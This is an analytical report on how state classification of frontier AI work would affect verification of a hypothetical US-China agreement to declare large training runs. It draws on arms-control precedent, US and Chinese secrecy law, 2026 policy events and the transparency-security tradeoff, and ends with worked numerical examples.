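# Classified frontier AI and the verification of international agreements

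## What has to be verified, and what secrecy could hide

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies build most of them, largely in the United States and China. Several researchers have proposed that states agree on limits for this work, or at least on rules for warning one another about it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missiles. Rivals are unlikely to sign such an agreement, or to keep it for long, unless each can check the other's compliance. Governments may classify frontier AI work, which means using state secrecy rules to limit access to authorised people and punish disclosure. They may also move it into a state project, one that a government owns or directs. Either step could change what other states are able to check, to a degree that depends on what has to be verified.

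### Verification, monitoring and judgement

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Monitoring gathers the evidence for that judgement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* makes the same distinction and places the judgement at the political level. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, adds a step between the two, the analysis that turns raw data into a picture of the other side's activities.

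Suppose a satellite photographs a new building with unusually large cooling equipment. Taking the photograph is monitoring. An analyst's estimate that the building holds about 20,000 AI chips is analysis. A government's decision that the building breaks an agreement, and that the breach matters, is a compliance judgement.

Evidence alone rarely settles that judgement. Woolf points out that no treaty is completely verifiable, so the parties must decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. In the 1970s the US government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also meant detecting smaller breaches that mattered only politically, though Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike once officials had to defend a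 treaty before the Senate. US law also treats verifiability as a matter of degree. A section of the US Code, govinfo's *Verification of compliance*, requires the Secretary of State to tell Congress how far the components of an arms control agreement can be verified.

In the test-ban talks of 1963, such standards were only loosely based on the science. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. (In an on-site inspection, the inspecting state, or an international body acting for the parties, sends inspectors to a place in the host state, the state under scrutiny, according to agreed rules.) Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had derived either number, and both were political estimates of how much doubt was tolerable.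 The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### Why proposals start from compute

Compute means the AI chips a developer uses to train or run a model, and the number of operations those chips perform. Most proposals for checking AI start there, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons. Frontier models need a great deal of compute, and the amount used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade. It sits in large clusters that draw power and give off heat. A state can withhold chips from someone, which is hardly possible with data or algorithms once copies are circulating. Compute can also be counted, and its supply is concentrated, with one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,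 2025) found the alternatives worse, since electricity has too many other uses and stored code or data takes up very little space.

The compute of a training run (the process in which chips adjust a model's parameters to fit data) is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, times the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at approximately 10^25. Counting chips is useful even to an inspector who cannot look inside them and has no idea of the efficiency, because assuming 100% still gives a ceiling, here about 8 × 10^25 operations.

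Training compute is a proxy for the abilities people worry about, and Daley expects it to become less reliable. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, and reasoning models gain ability from the compute they use while answering, without a new training run. Daley still defends the measure for the near term, arguing that a large run is a visible industrial event that leaves evidence before anyone can deploy the model.

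### The example agreement

Daley also supplies a test case specific enough to try arguments on. In it, the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Declared runs may go ahead under monitoring, but an undeclared run above the threshold is a violation, whatever the finished model can do.

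This arrangement gives each side warning of the other's large training runs without limiting how powerful a model either may build. It is weaker than a cap on capability and therefore more plausible, but it still assumes that both sides have an interest in giving notice. A state that expects a short lead in AI to turn into lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rival, and Daley concedes that no amount of monitoring would create that interest.

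Daley sets no figure for the threshold. If it were 10^26 operations, the 10,000 chips in the illustration would take almost ten months to reach it, and 100,000 such chips would take about one month. Larger clusters therefore leave less time to catch a violation. If a regime discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

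To carry out the agreement, each country would pass laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly governed secretariat would compare reports based on these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host state protect its secrets but still require it to answer whether it had complied. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. In practice, the agreement would also need the cooperation of other states that host relevant chips, which the two-party case leaves out.

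No agreement of this kind exists. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. In November the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A dialogue and an incident channel need no inspectors. A promise about human involvement in military decisions could well need them, but it is hard to see what they would inspect. If large training runs had to be declared, inspectors could at least count them.

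### Declared runs and undeclared ones

To verify the example agreement, the inspecting state has to confirm that the host state has described its declared compute use accurately and has left no large use undeclared. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on these two tasks. If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies.

Nuclear inspectors call this pair correctness and completeness. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. In 1991, the discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq showed how much such checks could miss. The agency's member states responded in 1997 with a model protocol that widened both what states must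 report and where inspectors may go. Even in South Africa, which had given up its weapons voluntarily, the IAEA needed "any time, anywhere" access to satisfy itself that the declarations were complete.

For AI, Baker and colleagues divide each task again, into checking whether a declaration is false and checking whether an honest declaration describes something forbidden. The second check is almost unnecessary under the example agreement, because the agreement allows declared and monitored runs. Inspectors would not have to test what a model can do or read its training data for banned content, which avoids much of the intrusion that stricter agreements would bring.

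Undeclared use can happen in a known data centre, for instance when an operator reports using its chips to answer customers' questions but trains a new model on them. It can also happen on chips whose location the host state has concealed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state trying to cheat would spread a training run over many sites, so even clusters of some 5,000 chips might need monitoring. They therefore put more hope in tracking chips from the factory onwards than in searching for secret buildings.

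A verification regime is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater picks the easiest route. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration and a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the regime's overall chance of catching a cheater would be close to 20%. Baker and colleagues add that a state could do half a run on hidden chips and half on unaccounted time at a declared site, escaping notice in both places. They propose setting the detection bar for each verification task below the agreement's threshold, perhaps at half.

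Wasil and colleagues sort the possible sources of evidence for either task into three kinds. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals collection, and need no access from the host state. Access-dependent methods, mainly on-site inspections, work only if the host state lets people in. Hardware-dependent methods rely on features in AI chips, or devices attached to them, that report where the chips are or how they are being used.

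Secrecy interferes with the two tasks differently. At a declared site, the host state has admitted that the site exists, but secrecy limits what inspectors may measure, read or ask. They may know the address, the power supply and even the number of chips without being able to tell what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues say it is a large step from locating a data centre to determining its use. At an undeclared site, secrecy helps hide the site's existence. Wasil and colleagues list tight security and a small staff among the ways to defeat whistleblowers, and classified programmes routinely have tight security.

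### Who controls the work, and how secret it is

Who controls frontier AI and whether it is classified are separate questions. A government could take over frontier AI without making it secret, and work that stays with companies could be classified. All four combinations of control and classification have at least one real or proposed example, though one combination has few examples at the frontier.

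Ordinary commercial development is company-run and unclassified, but it can still be secret. Firms guard their model weights (the numbers that training produces) and their methods, sometimes strictly, through trade-secret law, contracts and security measures. The state can also intervene while companies still own the models. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes this to the US government and not to any technical or business cause. The administration also has a framework for AI models that it has not published, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists among the unknowns whether it prevents the sharing of models with foreign governments. If it does, a state can close a model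 to foreign examiners without classifying it.

Companies also do classified work. The Decoder describes a Pentagon plan under which firms such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models on classified military data in accredited data centres, with company staff admitted only if they hold a security clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* reports the same plan, citing MIT Technology Review. This goes further than existing arrangements. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 to let AI systems from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX into its classified networks. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier arrangement in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure platforms that hosted the AI. The example agreement would not cover running a finished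 model on a secret network, because that is not a training run. Training a copy on secret data is a training run, but it probably falls well below any threshold aimed at frontier models. A company that trained a frontier model from the start in an accredited facility would be a harder case.

The usual model for a classified state AI project is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to acquire artificial general intelligence. Even this proposal relied on contracts with AI and cloud companies, so the line between state and company control may be blurred in practice. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

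Work that is both state-run and unclassified is the rarest kind at the frontier. One example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 with its weights and training data, but it was never among the most capable models. Wasil and colleagues mention a far more ambitious idea, a joint international project that would develop advanced AI for its members while the same work became illegal elsewhere. Such a project would need strong security against outsiders, but it could hardly be secret from the governments that ran it.

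In the example agreement, whom the host state has to compel depends on who controls the project. If companies run the projects, the state must pass and enforce laws, and if a firm cheats, the inspecting state has to work out whether the government knew. The government is directly responsible for the conduct of a state project. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major projects will involve the state and that governments with ample resources will be the ones trying to evade the rules. Classification determines who may lawfully see the evidence, and foreign inspectors are the people state secrecy rules are most intended to exclude.

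If classification rules out inspection, the inspecting state has only its own intelligence to rely on. The American and Soviet missile agreements of 1972 worked on that basis, but they limited launchers and missile defence sites, which satellites could count, whereas a training run has no comparable form visible from above. Where formal inspection is possible, state secrecy could make it easier or harder than company secrecy does. A government can order its own laboratory to admit inspectors, and it may have decades of practice in escorting foreign inspectors around military sites. A company has no such practice, and its lawyers may object, but it is usually protecting commercial value. A contract or a court can compensate a company for losing that value more readily than it can compensate a state for losing a military advantage.

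## What it means to classify frontier AI

The US government can keep AI work from foreigners in several ways, only some of which are classification in the strict sense. The differences would matter to Chinese inspectors under the example agreement, because an official might need a treaty to show them one document but only a licence to show them another. For each legal instrument, it is useful to know who decides what it restricts, whether it covers information that a private company created by itself, and whether an official may lawfully show the material to a foreign inspector.

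### How American law keeps information secret

Most classification rests on a presidential order, which since 2009 has been Executive Order 13526. The president and officials the president authorizes may classify information if they expect its disclosure to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have had it produced. A training method that a company developed with its own money and keeps to itself doesn't meet this requirement, but the results of a government test of the company's model do. The executive branch can later declassify the material, or share it with a foreign government while it stays classified, generally without asking Congress. The obstacles to showing it to a Chinese inspector would therefore be more political than legal.

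The Atomic Energy Act is stricter. It defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and on the production of the material for them. Such data is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials have removed it from the category, so lawyers call it "born secret". Even a private physicist's notebook can contain Restricted Data. The government needs a formal agreement under the Act to share it with another state, although since 1994 the permitted purposes have included verifying a treaty. Frontier AI as such is not in the category. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law.

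Invention secrecy orders also apply to private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Commissioner for Patents must order that a patent application be kept secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it. Even inventors who have never taken public money may disclose the invention only with official permission, which could in principle extend to disclosure to a foreign inspector. But an order requires a patent application, and a laboratory that protects its training methods as trade secrets has no reason to file one.

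Under export controls, the Commerce Department decides which commercial technologies need a licence before they go abroad. The controls don't make information secret, and an American company may still show the technology to any American. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, which would apply to a foreign inspector. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese inspector in California would therefore require a licence. Commerce can grant one, and its regulations already exempt some shipments to nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates for their official work.

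Nondisclosure terms are contracts, so the parties decide what they cover, and the company can release an official from them. If the company refuses, disclosure can be a crime as well as a breach of contract, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it illegal for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learned in their work unless another law authorises it. A law that put the example agreement into effect could authorise such disclosure.

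Of these instruments, a born-secret rule for AI would probably cause an inspectorate the most trouble, because no official could waive it case by case. If Congress ever wrote one, the difficulty for inspectors would depend largely on whether it copied the exception for treaty verification.

### The First Amendment obstacle

Mark and Scher expect that a scheme to classify AI research would raise First Amendment problems, so they first consider which parts of AI are speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged the licensing rules that kept him from publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The courts sided with him because researchers use source code to communicate ideas, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. By the same reasoning, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which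 engineers write and discuss, but probably not model weights. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question remains open.

If research is protected speech, an order against publishing it is a "prior restraint", which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The papers were already classified when the newspaper obtained them. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying information is not enough, because the government still has to enforce the classification.

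The government did win one such case in a lower court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher call this the only case to deal directly with the born-secret rule. No higher court ruled on it, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was already known. Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power, and they found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

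The evidence has since become less speculative, at least in cryptography, where AI companies found real weaknesses in 2026. But the same companies say these weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public, which would weaken the government's case if its lawyers had to prove immediate damage.

The First Amendment is also a narrower obstacle than it may seem. It protects people who want to publish, but frontier companies rarely want to publish their best methods. A company that accepts secrecy terms in return for a government contract is unlikely to sue over them. The First Amendment also gives a foreign inspectorate no right to see anything.

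### How far the United States had gone by December 2026

The US government has not classified frontier AI as a whole. Its main public step is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

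The standard used to assess the models is classified, while companies still control the models and their training. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law far more forcefully. It sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, causing the 18-day outage in June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Such letters are normally confidential,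 and the public read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days after it was sent. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found it novel both to treat a model itself as controlled technology and to treat remote use of it as an export. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce relaxed the controls at the end of the month.

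The legal argument over the letter affects what inspectors could do. Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model's weights is probably a "release" of technology, but that sending prompts and receiving answers probably is not, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If the Harvard argument is right, a foreign inspector would need a licence to handle the weights but perhaps not to prompt the finished model. Counting chips and reading power meters would give the inspector even less access to the model, though other export rules might cover details of the chips or the cluster.

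In August the administration agreed with leading companies on the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. It chose not to publish the framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described its contents from sources and press reports. The framework apparently covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, and excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During the review, models are kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have limited access. Officials reportedly want to review models as close to launch as possible. Training is over by then, so the framework may delay a release but cannot provide the advance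 notice of training runs that the example agreement requires.

Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group in late June at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. A Tech Policy Press article suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability screen, so developers know whether they face review. A published computing screen would also suit the example agreement, because both governments would have to apply the same threshold.

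Some AI work is already classified in the full sense, notably the models that the Pentagon runs, or plans to have companies train, on secret networks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The weights of a model trained on classified data would almost certainly be classified too, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. A company could then hold a version of its own commercial model that most of its employees are not allowed to access.

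The cryptography episode is harder to categorize. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. The statement mentions no classification order, so on the public record this is company secrecy worked out with the government.

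That may change. On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters report published a day later in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The same sources said the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and arrangements for the agency to see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

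A clearance requirement would fit poorly with Executive Order 13526, because clearances control access to government information and the companies made these discoveries themselves. The NSA could rely on contracts or on the companies' consent. Without either, it would probably need a new law, and a researcher who wanted to publish could then bring the kind of case Mark and Scher describe. Bernstein's lawsuit was part of a similar fight in the 1990s over encryption controls, which The Jerusalem Post describes as a failed attempt to restrict many advanced programs.

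VandeHei also claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names neither the models nor Axios's sources, so the claim is hard to assess. It is at least consistent with the NSA deputy director's statement in August that the agency had a key role in the testing programme, reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If VandeHei is right, the US government knows a good deal about models that outsiders have not heard of. That would help it make accurate declarations under the example agreement, but would leave China with less public evidence to check them against.

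### Chinese secrecy and export rules

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, last revised in 2024, covers matters that affect national security and interests, including science and technology. State bodies decide what is secret and assign it one of three levels, under the supervision of a national secrecy administration. The definition depends on the interests at stake, not on who owns or produced the information, so it gives the state more room than the American order does to classify a private company's work. The law also allows state secrets to be shared with foreigners under official procedures, so a Chinese official could lawfully brief an American inspector if the leadership wanted it. A researcher who objected to secrecy would have no realistic equivalent of a First Amendment case, and the Chinese constitution obliges citizens to keep state secrets.

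Since the mid-2010s China has also pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. Firms that take on classified weapons contracts need a secrecy qualification, so one company can run commercial and secret projects side by side. Pentagon contracts lead to much the same mix in the United States. Chinese firms are less free to refuse, though, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret.

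China also controls technology exports, through a catalogue with two tiers. Companies need a licence from the Chinese commerce authorities to export restricted technologies, and they may not export prohibited ones. A 2020 revision added several AI technologies to the restricted tier, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation. The regulations behind the catalogue cover transfers abroad through trade, investment and technical cooperation. An inspection does not clearly fit any of these categories, but if the catalogue covered the technical details of a Chinese cluster, an American inspector would be safer with an explicit exemption. A Chinese inspector might similarly need a licence from the US Commerce Department.

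### What the example agreement needs disclosed

A government that classifies frontier AI might be restricting access to a file or hiding a building, and these affect verification very differently. The file is usually the weights, perhaps the most valuable thing a laboratory has, since anyone who copies them can run the model. But an inspector could learn little from the weights about how much compute went into making them. A common estimate for training a standard language model is six operations per parameter (each number in the weights) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^25 operations. If the threshold for declaring a run were 10^26 operations, nobody would have to declare that one. Training the same model on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the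 threshold, but the file would be the same size. Some proposed checks rerun a sample of the training and do need the weights, but sealed equipment could do this without showing them to an inspector.

Suppose the host state publishes all its weights but conceals a site with 20,000 chips. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, the site would reach 10^26 operations in a little under five months. Inspectors could visit every declared data centre and read every log without finding a false entry. Satellites or chip sales records might still expose the site, but until then inspectors would not know where to look for it.

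Secrecy about what the chips at a declared site are doing falls between these cases. Inspectors who may only count the chips can still work out the most computing the site could do. But 100,000 such chips at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so that limit would not rule out a violation. The inspectors would also need to be able to tell one large run from many small jobs, though not to know what the jobs were for or which ministry had ordered them.

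Most of what Washington and the companies kept secret in 2026, including the cyber benchmark and the cryptographic methods, could stay secret under the example agreement. But if an agreement capped what models can do, inspectors would need test results. A training site whose work was classified would be a problem even for the example agreement, and a much worse one if the site's existence were also secret.

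| What may be secret | Usual source of the secrecy | Must the host state disclose it under the example agreement? | Effect on verification if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Company secrecy, export controls, or classification if the training data is classified | No | Very small |
| Methods | Company secrecy, or classification in government-funded work | No | Small, because inspectors can assume full efficiency and calculate a ceiling |
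| Test results | Classified government tests, or company choice | No | None here, but serious under a cap on capability |
| Workload | Customer confidentiality, or classification on military networks | Partly: the size and timing of large runs, and evidence that smaller jobs are not pieces of one | Serious, because only the ceiling from chip counts remains |
| A site's purpose | Classification | Partly: that it holds chips the agreement covers, but not whom they serve | Moderate if the chips are declared, serious if the site passes for something else |
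| A site's existence | Classification of the whole programme | Yes, if it holds enough covered chips to matter | Severe, because inspectors cannot visit it and must rely on intelligence and chip records |

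## Why evidence of compliance can also expose secrets

Under the example agreement, inspectors visiting a declared site to count chips and check on large runs would also notice things such as where the guards stand or how often the power fails. A rival could use some of this information in a conflict, and a state that expects this may refuse an agreement it would otherwise want.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

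Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, develop a formal theory of this problem. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that saves money and leaves each as strong as the race would have. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, so a good theory has to explain why states so rarely do.

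In their model, the host state can arm in secret. It also chooses whether to stay closed, which leaves the inspecting state with only its own intelligence, or to open itself to monitoring, which makes detection more likely. The host will keep a deal only if cheating doesn't pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. A host that succeeds can expect W, compared with V if the other side catches and punishes it. The left-hand side is what a cheater puts at risk. S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. The host loses this reward if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the inspecting state detects a failed attempt, which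 happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ makes later payoffs count for less. The faster a state can arm, and the more it gains from arming, the higher τ has to be.

The inspecting state also learns things from its access that would help it in a war or an arms race. If it learns enough, it will gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and it can't credibly promise not to exploit it. This limits how much access a host can safely give.

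A deal is possible without inspectors if intelligence gathering alone is likely enough to detect cheating. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if inspectors can have enough access to deter cheating without endangering the host's security. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between these two needs the transparency-security tradeoff.

Without the tradeoff, Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal, however much the host could gain by cheating. If monitoring were perfect, the inspecting state would respond to cheating at once, so the host would get only what it would have got without a deal. This result assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is more plausible for a few known sites than for every warehouse in China or the United States. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as they can in the example agreement.

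The tradeoff is more severe when the inspected activity is carried out near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild for civilian firms in a country with a free press, and severe for facilities that the military owns and runs. If they are right, moving frontier training onto a military base makes inspection more dangerous for the government, even if the chips and training runs stay the same.

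### Evidence from past arms races

Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing weapons programmes and for protecting his life. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger them.

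High-level officials in Washington took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff between proving compliance and exposing secrets, Iraq would have opened up and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a strong claim, since the US government was already trying to remove Saddam. It is easier to accept that officials misread the obstruction. The same mistake could happen again, because a classified AI site that turns inspectors away to protect a code-breaking programme looks the same from outside as one that is hiding a training run.

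Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or land forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how little equipment it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state behind in AI might be just as anxious to hide how few chips it has.

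The tradeoff became milder during negotiations for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting Soviet strength.

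These cases show that governments took the tradeoff seriously, but not how often it was decisive. The arms races Coe and Vaynman studied account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries, which indicates the stakes but not how much agreements could have saved. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman also argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. Gorbachev took power in 1985, so the INF Treaty fits this explanation as well as the tradeoff.

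### Which technologies have the worst tradeoff

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why the tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. If it is low, the inspecting state needs more access to confirm compliance. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, an inspection exposes more, because other valuable activities rely on the same equipment or share the building.

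Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these properties. Long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish since the 1970s and have few other uses, and the superpowers limited them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so states have tolerated intensive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where arms control agreements cover almost no technology.

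Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspectors to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement that followed. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, and that the change was in how different the two kinds of rocket looked. If so, a host state can make its compliance easier to check by building its military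 and civilian systems to look different.

Daley places frontier compute between missiles and biotechnology. A large cluster is conspicuous, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army, which makes the cluster hard to distinguish by Vaynman and Volpe's definition. The example agreement avoids much of this difficulty because it applies whatever a run is for, and inspectors may be able to recognise training without reading what is on the chips. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) overview of workshop papers, describes a classifier by Rahman and Tajdari that recognises training from hardware signals such as memory use and power consumption. They also propose a way to build classifiers that catch disguised training.

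To confirm that a training run stayed under the agreed threshold, inspectors might want to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley notes that the same facts could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A state could expose less by keeping its large training runs in buildings used for nothing else, though it would lose some flexibility in how it uses its chips.

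### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that a host state would gain 30 from an undeclared run that nobody detects and lose 100 if the inspecting state caught it. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth 30(1 − p) − 100p on average. This falls to zero when p is 30/130, or about 0.23, so detection has to be at least that likely to remove the expected gain from cheating.

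Suppose intelligence alone gives a probability of 0.10. A low figure is reasonable for a state that hides its chips well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that under active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Suppose also that full access would add 0.40, and partial access a proportionate share. Reaching 0.23 would then require the host to allow (0.23 − 0.10)/0.40, or about a third, of full access.

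If the agreement is worth 10 to the host, and full access to a commercial data centre would expose secrets worth 20, the necessary third of that access exposes about 6.5 and the host can sign. At a classified site, where full access would expose secrets worth 60, the same third exposes about 19.6 and the deal fails. A filter, meaning a device or procedure that reduces leakage without weakening detection, can make the deal possible again. A filter that cuts leakage to a quarter lowers the loss to about 4.9, and even one that cuts it by half would be just enough.

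Other assumptions have a larger effect on the result.

| Changed assumption | Share of full access needed | Price to the host, against a benefit of 10 | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site: the gain from cheating doubles to 60 | 69% | 13.8 | No |
| Classified site, no filter: intelligence alone gives 0.20 | 8% | 4.6 | Yes |
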